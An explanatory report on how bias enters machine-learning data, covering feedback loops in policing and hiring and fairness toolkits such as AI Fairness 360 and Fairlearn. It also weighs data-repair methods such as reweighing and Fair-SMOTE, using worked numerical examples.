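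The runaway effect depends on using only crimes that officers discover. Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is present. If the model weights reported and discovered crimes equally and both reflect the true rates, the effect largely disappears. In the 10% and 11% example, the model's formula then gives A 46.4% of the patrols, close to the correct 47.6%. For the two Oakland areas, it gives the busier one about 60% instead of 56.7%. Reports are imperfect too, since people in some areas report crime less often, and Ensign and colleagues warn that their solutions might fail if the records do not follow true crime rates.

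Their correction is similar to weighting clicks. If the officer goes to A on 90% of days, the software discards 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. Equal crime rates then produce equal numbers of records. In the simulations, this moved the patrols towards the correct shares without changing PredPol's algorithm.

#### Evidence from the field

There is much less field evidence for a runaway loop. Earlier work by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, which Ensign and colleagues describe as an empirical demonstration, was also a simulation. It combined Oakland's police records with an artificial population of drug users.

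The closest field test is a randomised trial in Los Angeles, which Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler reported in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018). An algorithm chose where officers patrolled on some days, and a human analyst chose on others. The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two, which is evidence against a large immediate effect on who gets arrested. However, the analyst may have had similar biases to the algorithm, and two of the three researchers had helped to found PredPol. The trial also focused on burglary and vehicle crime, which victims often report, so the loop should be weaker there than for drug crime. It did not test whether arrests skewed predictions over the following years.

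### When people review a recommendation

A person who makes the final decision could correct an unfair recommendation or add their own bias. In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) show how removing sex from a model can leave a reviewer's bias unchanged.

Suppose a reviewer believes that men score 10 points higher than women on a test, when they actually score the same. A model that ignores sex gives the reviewer one average for everyone. In a simple version of Gillis and colleagues' theory, the reviewer adjusts the estimates for men and women by the same amount, so the 10-point difference remains. If the model gives separate averages for men and women, the reviewer can learn that the averages are equal. A reviewer who gives the new information a weight of 0.8 and the old belief a weight of 0.2 would reduce the difference to 2 points.

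Gillis and colleagues tested this idea by asking people to estimate strangers' scores on a maths test. Participants saw each stranger's age, sex and education, along with the average score of similar people. For some participants, this average combined men and women, while for others it covered only the stranger's sex. Women had done better on the test, but participants who saw the combined average estimated lower scores for women than for men. Those who saw separate averages showed no clear difference between their estimates for men and women. Participants mainly misjudged how education related to the scores of each sex, rather than simply rating women below men with the same profile. The results were preliminary, and a maths quiz has lower stakes than a hiring decision.

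Reviewers can also adopt a bias they did not start with. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job applicants using simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, people chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, people followed them up to 90% of the time. Because the human decisions were real, this is direct evidence that a reviewer may pass on a bias instead of correcting it.

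In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot tested whether such effects last after the recommendation is gone. Participants saw groups of 12 faces and judged whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. They answered "more sad" about 53% of the time, a slight bias. A neural network trained on their answers said "more sad" about 65% of the time. When new participants worked with this network, the share of "more sad" answers they gave before seeing its answer rose from about 50% to about 56%.

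In the experiment, bias thus passed from people to a model, and from the model to new people. Participants who saw other people's answers instead did not become similarly biased. This was partly because the network was more biased than people were, and partly because people treated advice differently when they believed it came from AI. In another experiment, people saw images of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, most of which showed white men. Afterwards, they were more likely to choose a white man when asked who was most likely to be a financial manager. The same research found that an accurate system could improve people's judgments.

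Talking to a language model can have a similar influence. *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people discussed political questions with a chatbot that leaned liberal, leaned conservative or was neutral. People moved towards the chatbot's position, even when it conflicted with their own party's. Because the researchers instructed the chatbots to be partisan, the experiment shows how people respond to bias but does not measure how biased ordinary assistants are. It also measured opinions soon after the conversation, so it does not show how long the change lasts.

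### Training on text written by models

Language models' output can also become training data, because people publish it and developers may collect it to train the next model. Rare material is the most likely to be lost this way. Suppose a dialect makes up 1% of a collection, and a model trained on that collection writes 100 texts, each with a 1% chance of using the dialect. The chance that none of them uses it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, a later model trained only on those texts could not learn the dialect.

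In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the one before. The quality of the text declined over the generations as the models lost rare material. The decline was much smaller when 10% of the original human text remained in the training data. This deliberately closed loop shows what could happen on the Web if machine-made text replaced human writing. It is a poor measure of what has already happened, because developers usually add new text to old collections and filter it.

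Preserving the quality of a model's text may not stop a bias from growing. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on its own continuations of political news. Its political slant increased over the rounds, even with methods that prevented the general decline in quality. A developer who checked only whether the text remained fluent would miss the growing slant. Like the other closed loop, this was a laboratory experiment, and GPT-2 is far weaker than current assistants.

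### How these effects become data bias

The next dataset a builder collects includes the effects of people's behaviour, like the busy recruiter's choices in the hiring example. A builder who finds a skew in that data can reasonably call it measurement bias or representation bias, but the label can obscure the fact that an earlier version of the system helped produce the skew.

The records alone often cannot settle this. For a search result, the click rate is the chance that people see it multiplied by the chance that they click once they have seen it:

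click rate = chance of being seen × chance of a click if seen

A result with 100 clicks in 1,000 searches could have been visible to everyone and appealed to 10% of them, or visible to a quarter of users and appealed to 40% of those. The result should be ranked differently in each case, but the number of clicks is the same, and collecting more data of the same kind would not show which one occurred.

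In Lambrecht and Tucker's figures, men clicked on the careers advertisement 3,570 times and women 3,507 times. A dataset of clicks would therefore look almost balanced, and only the records of who saw the advertisement would show that Facebook had displayed it to men 28% more often.

Builders can detect some of these effects by recording what users saw. A search engine can store the position of every result it displayed, and an employer can store the recommendation a recruiter saw alongside the final decision. Small random changes also help. The swaps on the scientific search engine showed how position affected clicks because the same result appeared in different places for reasons unrelated to its quality. Random changes are harder to justify in policing or hiring, where they affect people's liberty or income.

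Even a complete record only describes how people responded to the old system. Many fairness studies reuse fixed datasets, in which the labels stay the same whatever a new model predicts. In use, a different model would show recruiters different applicants or send officers to different streets, which would change the next set of labels. To measure that response, researchers have to test the new model with people or simulate their behaviour, and the accuracy of a simulation depends on its assumptions about them.

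## Software that detects data bias and how it is used

Developers can check a dataset for bias before training a model. Most of the checks are counts and comparisons that could be done in a spreadsheet, but software runs them faster and charts the results. The best-known packages, called fairness toolkits, measure differences between groups and often include methods to reduce them. Many of these measures and methods apply to a finished model's predictions rather than to the dataset.

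### Checks on the records

The simplest check is to count the records for each group, overall and in combination with other traits. The table shows these counts for the 100 applicants in the hiring example, split by type of job as in the illustration of Simpson's paradox.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Applied for engineering jobs | 40 | 5 |
| Applied for clerical jobs | 10 | 45 |
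| Hired, all jobs | 60% | 20% |
| Hired, engineering | 73% | 80% |
| Hired, clerical | 10% | 13% |

The sexes are balanced overall, but only 5 women applied for engineering jobs. Each further trait multiplies the number of combinations. Two sexes, four age bands, five ethnic groups and two disability categories make 80 groups, so 100 applicants would average just over one per group, and many groups would be empty.

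The lower half of the table shows label rates, meaning the share of each group with the favourable label. A builder should ask whether chance could explain a gap between them. If p is the share of all applicants hired, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, the typical size of a chance difference is:

standard error = √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

For all jobs, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.04), or about 0.1. The gap of 0.4 is four times as large, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. For engineering jobs, the gap is 0.075 in women's favour but the standard error is 0.21, so five women are too few to show which sex had the better chance.

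Values can also be missing more often in one group than in another. Suppose the number of years of experience is blank for 2 men, both rejected, and for 10 women, 5 of them hired. A builder who deletes incomplete records is left with 48 men, 30 of them hired, and 40 women, 5 of them hired. The hiring rates are then 0.625 for men and 0.125 for women, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's falls from 0.33 to 0.2, although the hiring decisions are the same.

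To find proxies for sex, the builder can try to predict it from the other features. If 30 women and 2 men had career breaks on their CVs, guessing "woman" for everyone with a break and "man" for everyone else would be right for 78 of the 100 applicants. Deleting the sex column would therefore leave much of that information in the data. The test doesn't settle what to do about a proxy, because a feature such as experience may differ between men and women and still matter for the job.

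Wrong labels are harder to find. One method trains a model on part of the records, predicts the labels of the rest, and flags any label to which the model assigns a low probability. This can catch clerical errors, but it can mislead when the labels reflect prejudice. A model that used only each applicant's sex would give men a 60% chance of the label "hired" and women a 20% chance. The least likely label would be "hired" on a woman's record, so the method would flag the 10 women the managers hired before any of the 40 they rejected.

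When several people label the same records, the builder can measure how far they agree. Cohen's kappa adjusts for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose two managers separately reread all 100 applications, each recommends 30 men and 10 women, and they make the same decision on 40 people of each sex. Observed agreement is 0.8 for both sexes. Agreement expected by chance is 0.52 for men and 0.68 for women; it is higher for women because both managers reject most of them. Kappa is therefore 0.58 for men and 0.38 for women. A low kappa suggests that the labels are unreliable, but a high kappa doesn't show that they are fair, because two managers with the same prejudice could agree perfectly.

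### Documentation

None of these checks shows who produced the labels or for what purpose. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed *datasheets* in 2018 to record such facts. A datasheet contains answers to a standard list of questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, labelling and suitable uses. Google's *data cards* are structured summaries that serve the same purpose. A datasheet for the hiring records could note that "hired" means a manager's decision, not proof of ability.

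*Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Karen Boyd in which datasheets helped engineers notice and understand ethical problems in training data. But a datasheet contains only what its writer knew and chose to include, so it won't mention the managers' prejudice if nobody at the company suspects it.

*Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025) distinguishes guidance tools from analysis tools, which calculate measures. Deon, for example, is a guidance tool that adds an ethics checklist to a software project from the command line. A checklist can prompt a team to ask whether a label is a good proxy, but the team still has to find the answer.

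### Pictures and text

Image datasets seldom record people's sex or ethnicity, so an auditor has to get this information from captions, annotators or another model. REVISE, a Princeton University research tool, uses the available annotations to report which objects appear with which people, how images portray men and women, and where in the world the images come from. Google's Facets draws interactive charts that help developers spot gaps in a dataset.

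Text auditors often count which words occur together more than chance would predict. The usual measure is pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 captions mention a woman and 50 mention a kitchen. If the two were unrelated, about 20 captions would mention both. If 40 do, the pair is twice as common as expected and the PMI is 1. PMI measures the association in the text but doesn't identify its cause. The captions may accurately describe the pictures, or their writers may have assumed that the person in the kitchen was a woman.

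If an auditor uses a model to guess each person's group, the model's errors affect the audit's results. For example, a face classifier that often misclassifies dark-skinned women would miscount them, even though their absence from the data is what the auditor most needs to detect.

### Three fairness toolkits

AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn and Aequitas are among the best-known toolkits. All three work mainly with tables. A user marks which column holds the outcome and which columns define the groups, and the software calculates the measures.

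Of the three tools, only IBM's AI Fairness 360 is designed to examine both a model's output and a dataset without predictions. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes a package with more than 71 measures of bias and nine methods to reduce it. The user supplies features, labels and protected attributes, and specifies which label is favourable and which group is privileged. For the hiring table, with men as the privileged group, the toolkit would report a difference of −0.4 and a ratio of 0.33 before any model is trained.

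It can also calculate *consistency*, which compares each person's label with the labels of similar people:

consistency = 1 − average of |yᵢ − mean label of i's nearest neighbours|

If the managers rejected a woman but hired four of the five applicants most like her, her term in the average is 0.8. A score of 1 means that similar people always had the same label, but those labels can still be unfair. If most women's nearest neighbours are other women because of features such as career breaks, an employer that rejected nearly all the women would score well.

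Most of the other measures need a second dataset with the model's predictions. These include the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates.

Fairlearn began at Microsoft in 2018 and has had independent governance since 2021. Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023) describe its main tool, MetricFrame, in *Fairlearn*. MetricFrame takes true labels, predictions and group membership, splits the records by group, and calculates any chosen measure, such as accuracy or the error rate, for each group. To check a dataset, a user can pass in the old decisions as predictions to get each group's label rate. For the hiring records, Fairlearn's standard function would give an unsigned difference of 0.4, because it subtracts the lowest group's rate from the highest.

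Aequitas, from the University of Chicago, audits risk assessments. It takes predictions, actual outcomes and group attributes, and compares each group's error rates with those of a reference group. In 2018, Bellamy and colleagues described a companion website that accepted uploaded data, and a "fairness tree" that guided users to a suitable measure.

| Toolkit | Main input | Main report | Latest evidence of upkeep |
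|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fairness 360 | A table with labels and groups, with predictions for most measures | Gaps in labels or predictions, and consistency | Active in a study with data up to 2024 |
| Fairlearn | True labels, predictions and groups | Any chosen measure by group, with differences and ratios | New version in June 2026 |
| Aequitas | Predictions, outcomes and groups | Error rates relative to a reference group | Active in a study with data up to 2024 |

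Fairlearn has the strongest evidence of current maintenance. The *fairlearn* page on piwheels, a site that distributes Python packages, dates version 0.13.0 to October 2025 and version 0.14.0 to 7 June 2026. Fairlearn's *Installation and version guide* already has an entry for 0.15.0. Much of this work keeps the toolkit compatible with other software. For example, the *v0.14.0* notes list support for Python 3.13 and a newer release of SciPy, a scientific library.

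### Missing groups and wrong labels

All three toolkits need a record of who belongs to which group, so none of them could compare ethnic groups if the employer had never recorded applicants' ethnicity.

The toolkits also treat the label column as correct. In AI Fairness 360's design, Bellamy and colleagues write, "there is no functional difference between predictions and ground-truth data". This lets programmers use the output of one step as the input of the next, but the software then cannot detect that "hired" is a poor measure of ability. If managers' past hiring decisions are used as the ground truth, a model that copied them would pass the equal opportunity test.

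Similarly, a toolkit used to check the health-care algorithm that predicted costs could not have detected the difference in illness between Black and white patients if it had been given only costs as the true outcome.

Fairlearn's user guide explains construct validity, which is whether a number measures what it is supposed to. Weerts and colleagues reject the idea that software can fully "de-bias" a system, because the sources of unfairness are partly social. They write that in some cases the right response may be to argue against using the system at all.

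### Coverage of the three arrows

The table shows which tools inspect the data, a model's outputs or users' behaviour.

| Tool | Data (data to algorithm) | Model outputs (algorithm to user) | User behaviour (user to data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts, label rates and missing values | Yes | No | Only its traces in the records |
| Datasheets and data cards | Yes, in words | No | Only if the writer describes it |
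| REVISE and Facets | Yes | No | Only its traces in the records |
| AI Fairness 360 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fairlearn | Partly, if labels stand in for predictions | Yes | No |
| Aequitas | Partly, if labels stand in for predictions | Yes | No |
| ML-fairness-gym and Siren | No | In simulation | In simulation |

The last column of the table is nearly empty, and its only entries are simulators. Google's ML-fairness-gym models the long-term effects of automated decisions, and Siren models how people respond to news recommendations. A check on label rates will detect historical bias, which Mehrabi and colleagues classify as user-to-data bias, but it won't distinguish this from a skew that an earlier version of the system helped to cause.

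The gap comes more from missing records than from limits in the mathematics. In the hiring example, the employer could run Fairlearn twice, first on the model's recommendations and then on the recruiter's final choices. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's would be 0.33 in the first run and 0.18 in the second, which would show that part of the skew came from the recruiter. None of the three toolkits creates the log of recommendations and decisions that this comparison needs.

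### What developers do with the libraries

*Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* examined how people use 13 such libraries in public code on GitHub. A search in March 2025 found 1,885 candidate projects. Automatic and manual checks narrowed these to 204 that called one of the libraries.

About 71% of them were for learning or exploration. Tutorials on reducing bias alone made up 45%. The other 60 projects dealt with real-world applications:

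| Activity | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 32 | Credit approval, patients who drop out of HIV care, corruption in public contracts |
| Analysis | 20 | Monitoring services, clinical text |
| Operation | 8 | Automated model building, deployment |

The study probably underestimates the share of real-world use. The researchers left out real-world projects with a single contributor, which they regarded as private, but did not apply this rule to tutorials. Companies also keep most of their code off public sites, so the study is better evidence of what people publish than of how often businesses run these checks.

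By the paper's count, 66% of the projects used a library on the data after labelling, 63% after preparing the features and 43% after evaluating the model. Many used one at several stages. These figures seem to fit practitioners' emphasis on data, but they come from a keyword search and include some calls unrelated to bias. For example, one project counted at the data stage used only a function that converts comments into another format, which the paper says has no effect on fairness.

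Of the 60 real-world projects examined more closely, 50 used what the paper calls utility measures, such as counts of false positives. Developers can use these to compare groups, but calling one doesn't show that they did. Only 10 projects directly used a ready-made group measure such as the selection-rate difference. None used the measures for individuals or for combined subgroups, so a library is unlikely to have helped any of these developers notice a problem like that of the five women engineers.

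When the projects used a method to reduce bias, it acted on the training process in about 45% of cases, on the data in 38% and on the outputs in 17%. In the second Salerno survey, by contrast, the four most used practices were all part of data preparation. People can balance a dataset without a fairness library, so counts of library calls will miss some of that work.

### What they ask about

To identify common difficulties, the same study analysed 989 issues and 3,223 comments from the libraries' own GitHub pages. A program grouped the texts by the words they shared. The researchers read samples from each group, named the topics and merged similar ones until they had ten.

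The largest topic, with 33% of the discussions, was how to use datasets. These discussions concerned the sample datasets that come with the libraries, for example one that produced an error message, so they aren't further evidence that data is the main problem. Requests for opinions made up another 20%, and questions about preparing features 12%. Some people asked how to handle several sensitive features at once, or how two measures differed.

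The paper's abstract emphasises troubleshooting, but only 1% of the discussions fall under that topic, and installation problems are a separate topic. The opinions category also mixes users and developers, since some of its examples come from the libraries' developers debating how to build the software. The discussions are good evidence that people need advice on how to apply the libraries, but they don't provide a reliable ranking of users' difficulties.

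### Abandoned projects

Developers who choose a tool also need it to keep working. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025) used a model trained on 1,003 other repositories to classify public fairness projects, and found 32.2% active, 62.7% inactive and 5.1% archived by their owners. About 53% became inactive within their first three years. The paper gives the number of projects as 50, 61 or 62 in different places, so these percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest.

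AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn and Aequitas were among the active projects, which had about 14 more contributors on average than inactive ones. Projects from companies and other non-academic organisations tended to be the most active, although some academic tools were also active.

An inactive project may still be useful, because the formula for a selection-rate difference stays the same. But a library that nobody updates may stop working with new versions of Python, and a team that built its checks on it would then have to repair the library or start again.

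The range of tools is also narrow. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) examined 62 tools, of which 30 only detect bias and 32 also include ways to reduce it. Fifty-two support classification (sorting cases into categories), but only 10 support language models or other text systems. A quarter of the active tools offer guidance, such as checklists, instead of calculations. The study on abandoned projects has the same lead researcher and largely the same collection of tools, so the two studies' similar figures for active projects are not independent confirmation.

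### Practitioners at work with a toolkit

Deng and colleagues watched practitioners use two of the toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. The eleven who completed the study had all met fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. Before the session, each built a model from about 650 records of Portuguese school pupils to predict who needed extra tutoring. They then spent about half an hour exploring both toolkits and tried to apply one to their model, thinking aloud as they worked.

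Nine of the eleven assumed that sex was a sensitive feature. Seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring features such as sex or address, without considering whether other features might act as proxies. The career-break check is meant to catch this mistake. Removing a feature can also make an audit impossible, unless the builder keeps a separate copy of it to define the groups.

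The toolkits influenced how participants framed the problem. Of the seven who set out to predict a number, such as a grade, five switched to predicting a category once they saw that the toolkits supported this better. Only two participants in the study objected to letting the toolkit determine the type of problem. The change matters for the pupils because those just below a cut-off are treated very differently from those just above it, even if their predicted grades are almost the same.

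Most participants copied code from the toolkits' examples, and only one tried to reason through the implications of choosing a measure or sensitive feature. Their limited time could partly explain this, but several said they would do the same at work. In a survey that Deng and colleagues ran alongside the interviews, 14 of 24 respondents agreed they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem.

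Participants recognised that they lacked knowledge of Portuguese schools. Several wanted to ask education experts or the dataset's creators how the data had been collected and its features defined. The toolkits gave them little help at this stage. Deng and colleagues recommend adding visual tools such as Facets, instructions for writing datasheets, and warnings about common mistakes. Their study shows that a user can get a correct number from a toolkit without noticing that the question was badly framed, but it had few participants and an artificial task, so it can't show how often such mistakes occur in industry.

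### Why people adopt a toolkit

In *From Expectation to Habit*, Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024) surveyed 181 people in the software industry about what leads them to use fairness toolkits, with a questionnaire drawn from a general theory of technology adoption. They then used a statistical model to estimate a path coefficient for each factor, the expected change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when that factor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

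| Factor | Intention to use a toolkit | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that it will help with the job | 0.47 | Indirect, through intention |
| Habit | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Intention to use it | – | 0.16 |
| Organisational support | Not significant | Not significant |
| Ease of use | Not significant | – |
| Other people's opinions | Not significant | – |
| Enjoyment | Not significant | – |

Expected performance was the strongest influence on intention, and habit was the strongest on use. The habit result is less informative than it looks because people who often use a tool will naturally say that using it has become a habit, so the two answers partly measure the same thing. All the answers also came from a single survey, which can't show whether habit led to use or the reverse.

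The lack of an effect from colleagues and employers conflicts with what practitioners told Deng et al. In their survey, 22 of 24 respondents said demand from stakeholders was important in deciding whether to test for fairness. Ten of the eleven people they observed said a toolkit had to fit easily into their existing work, and eight noticed that Fairlearn resembled scikit-learn, a machine learning library they already used. The samples may explain part of the difference, because Voria et al. gave priority to people already familiar with fairness toolkits, who have less reason to worry about learning one. Another possible explanation is that pressure from an employer determines whether a team tests for fairness but has little effect on how useful its members expect a toolkit to be.

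## Methods that change the data and how well they work

Developers who find a skew in the training data can change the records before training, which is called pre-processing. In-processing changes the training itself, and post-processing changes the model's predictions afterwards. Recent trials suggest that pre-processing usually narrows the measured gap between groups with little loss of accuracy. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, tested three pre-processing methods on six prediction tasks. They measured the equal-opportunity gap, the difference between groups in how often people with the favourable label get the favourable prediction. The gap averaged 11.2 percentage points without repair and between 3.2 and 7.2 points with the three methods. None lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 points on any task.

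A smaller gap doesn't prove that the fault has gone. That depends on what the method changes and what it leaves alone.

### Collecting more data

Collecting more records from an under-served group helps most when the group's labels are accurate but the model has seen too few examples from the group. A developer can estimate the benefit in advance with a curve of error against sample size, like those of Chen, Johansson and Sontag. For example, if a model's error rate for women is 0.05 + 2/√n, where n is the number of women in the data, the rate is 15% with 400 women, 10% with 1,600 and 7.5% with 6,400. The first 1,200 extra records reduce the error rate by 5 percentage points, and the next 4,800 reduce it by only 2.5. Adding more records can't bring it below 5%.

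Extra features may help reduce the remaining bias. Mim describes a study by Zhang and colleagues in which adding features improved fairness by up to 38%, while a model with very few features could behave unpredictably even with a large dataset.

### Reweighing

If a builder can't get more records, they can make some of the existing ones count for more. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give each record a weight that depends on its group and label:

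weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The top of the fraction is the share of records that would have this combination if sex and hiring were unrelated. The bottom is the actual share. For the 100 applicants in the hiring example, the weights are:

| | Records | Calculation | Weight | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 30 | 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.3 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Hired women | 10 | 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.1 | 2 | 20 |
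| Rejected men | 20 | 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.2 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Rejected women | 40 | 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.75 | 30 |

The weighted hiring rate is 20 / 50, or 40%, for both sexes. During training, the computer multiplies each record's loss by its weight, so a mistake on a hired woman counts three times as much as a mistake on a hired man. The AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) code library includes this method.

Reweighing doesn't change the labels, so a suitable woman whom the managers rejected still counts as a rejection. It doesn't change the features either, so a model can still produce a gap through proxies. Suppose the model sees only whether an applicant has had a career break, as 30 women and 2 men have, and that the managers hired none of those 32. They hired 40 of the other 68 applicants, or 59%. Reweighing lowers that figure to 54%. A model that recommends anyone with a better than even chance will therefore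 recommend the 48 men and 20 women without a break, with or without the weights. The recommendation rates for men and women differ by 56 percentage points, even though their hiring rates in the weighted data are equal.

The weights usually change the model when the features are more informative. Builders can also search for weights instead of calculating them. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) takes this approach and concludes that how well it works depends on which fairness measure the search optimizes.

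### Resampling and relabelling

For training programs that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders resample the data, copying and dropping records until the groups reach the same balance. The employer would keep the records of 20 of the 30 hired men and 30 of the 40 rejected women, and duplicate the records of every hired woman and 10 of the rejected men. It could pick records at random or choose those nearest the border between hiring and rejection, on the theory that prejudice matters most in close decisions. In the public code that *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* examined, resampling was the most common way to repair data, used by 20.7% of projects.

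Relabelling changes the recorded decisions themselves. Kamiran and Calders calculate how many pairs of labels to switch:

pairs = gap × women × men / all applicants = 0.4 × 50 × 50 / 100 = 10

The builder trains a model to score the applicants, then marks the 10 highest-scoring rejected women as hired and the 10 lowest-scoring hired men as rejected. Each sex then has 20 hires. In Kamiran and Calders' experiments, relabelling and border-based resampling worked best, reducing discrimination with little loss of accuracy. Deleting the sensitive attribute didn't always remove the gap.

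### Transforming features

Changing the features can deal with proxies that reweighing misses. Disparate impact removal, as Mim describes it, changes a feature's distribution but keeps the ranking within each group. If the median man has 10 years of experience and the median woman has 6, the builder might record 8 for both and adjust everyone else to match. Linear-regression based training data debugging (LTDD) estimates the part of each feature that a person's sex predicts and removes it.

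Both methods can discard useful information. If two more years of experience make someone better at the job, the altered feature partly hides this. To adjust a new applicant's experience in the same way, the employer would also need to know the applicant's sex.

### Synthetic examples

Developers can also add synthetic records to a dataset. SMOTE, a standard method for balancing labels, generates each new record from two similar records that have the rarer label. This can make unfairness worse. In the Adult census data, only 24% of people have a high income, and 86% of those are men, so SMOTE generates mostly male high earners.

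Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies (2021), in *Bias in Machine Learning Software*, designed Fair-SMOTE to balance sex and label together:

1. Split the records by sex and label, which gives four groups.
2. In each smaller group, mix the values of a record and its two nearest neighbours to make a new record. Repeat until all four groups are the same size.
3. Train a simple model on the enlarged dataset, switch the sex on each record, and delete any record whose prediction changes.

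In the hiring example, all four groups would grow to 40. Of the 40 hired women, 30 would be synthetic records based on the 10 real ones, so they would resemble the women the managers already liked.

The table shows results for a logistic regression model, a simple standard classifier, on the census data.

| Training data | Accuracy | High earners found | False alarms | Selection-rate gap | Equal-opportunity gap |
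|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83% | 42% | 7% | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| SMOTE | 70% | 70% | 25% | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Fair-SMOTE | 73% | 71% | 25% | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that builders no longer have to sacrifice performance for fairness, based on the share of high earners found and a related score. But accuracy fell by 4 to 12 points across census, court, credit, heart and bank data. On the census data, it fell below the 76% a model would get by predicting a low income for everyone. Whether the loss of accuracy is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

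The last step of Fair-SMOTE flagged 3 to 19% of records as having biased labels. But this step checks whether the model's prediction depends on sex, not whether the label is right. For example, a wrongly rejected woman stays in the data as a rejection if the model would also reject a man with the same CV.

### Trials on the same tasks

Li and colleagues used three datasets, covering incomes, reoffending and credit defaults, and compared groups by sex, race or age. They applied eight methods to four kinds of model and averaged the results of three runs. The table summarises their figures across the six tasks.

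| Method | What it changes | Average equal-opportunity gap (points) | Tasks where the gap shrank (of 6) | Largest fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.2 | – | – |
| Correlation tuning | Data | 3.2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| FairMask | Data | 7.1 | 6 | 0.7 |
| LTDD | Data | 7.2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Adversarial training | Training | 12.0 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Equalized odds processing | Predictions | 2.6 | 6 | 4.1 |
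| Reject option | Predictions | 6.0 | 4 | 7.3 |
| MAAT | Several stages | 5.2 | 6 | 0.5 |
| MirrorFair | Several stages | 6.1 | 6 | 0.2 |

The gap shrank in 41 of the 48 comparisons. The three data methods narrowed it in 16 of their 18 comparisons and slightly lowered accuracy in 10. Equalized odds processing, which changes predictions until error rates match across groups, narrowed the gap most but lowered accuracy on every task.

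Ferrara writes that in-processing methods typically achieve the best balance of accuracy and fairness. This trial included only one, adversarial training, which penalises a model if a second model can guess a person's group from the first model's predictions. It slightly widened the average equal-opportunity gap but narrowed the selection-rate difference on five of the six tasks, so whether it improved fairness depends on the measure used. One method is also too few to judge the whole category.

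Data methods have the advantage of working with almost any model. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025), which proposes correlation tuning, notes that MirrorFair is hard to use with models that don't output probabilities.

An earlier trial, *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), examined who gains and who loses when eight methods are applied to five datasets and four kinds of model, with 20 runs each. The table shows the number of significant changes in selection rates across 256 comparisons.

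| Group | Rate rose | No significant change | Rate fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured by the original data | 19 | 104 | 133 |
| Disadvantaged by the original data | 164 | 84 | 8 |

Reweighing raised the disadvantaged group's average selection rate from 34.8% to 38.5% and lowered the favoured group's from 48.9% to 44.6%. Among people with the favourable label, the disadvantaged group's chance of a favourable prediction rose from 60.5% to 66.1% and the favoured group's fell from 70.4% to 64.6%, which slightly reversed the equal-opportunity gap.

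The two trials aren't independent of each other, because they share four researchers and several methods and datasets. One of the four researchers, Ying Xiao, also led the development of MirrorFair.

### Language models

Counterfactual augmentation adds a copy of each sentence in a text dataset with the gendered words swapped, so that "She is a nurse" also appears as "He is a nurse". A dataset with 80 sentences about female nurses and 20 about male ones ends up with 100 of each. Swapping words produces nonsense in sentences about pregnancy and leaves subtler cues unchanged, such as how a text describes a person. *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) proposes using a language model to guide the creation of extra examples instead.

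Filtering removes text that a classifier scores as harmful or low-quality. The classifier's mistakes can cause representation bias. If 1% of a collection is in a dialect, and the filter wrongly removes 20% of that text but only 5% of the rest, the dialect's share falls to 0.84%.

Choosing the examples in a prompt takes far fewer resources. Li and colleagues turned tables of data into sentences and asked GPT-4o-mini to classify people after seeing 16 labelled examples. They tried eight ways of selecting or altering the examples, such as balancing the groups. Conventional models with the usual repair methods did better, with gaps between groups 48 to 60% smaller and accuracy 11.1% higher on average. Four stronger models from 2025, including GPT-5, also did worse than the conventional models on the census data, though this may not hold for newer models.

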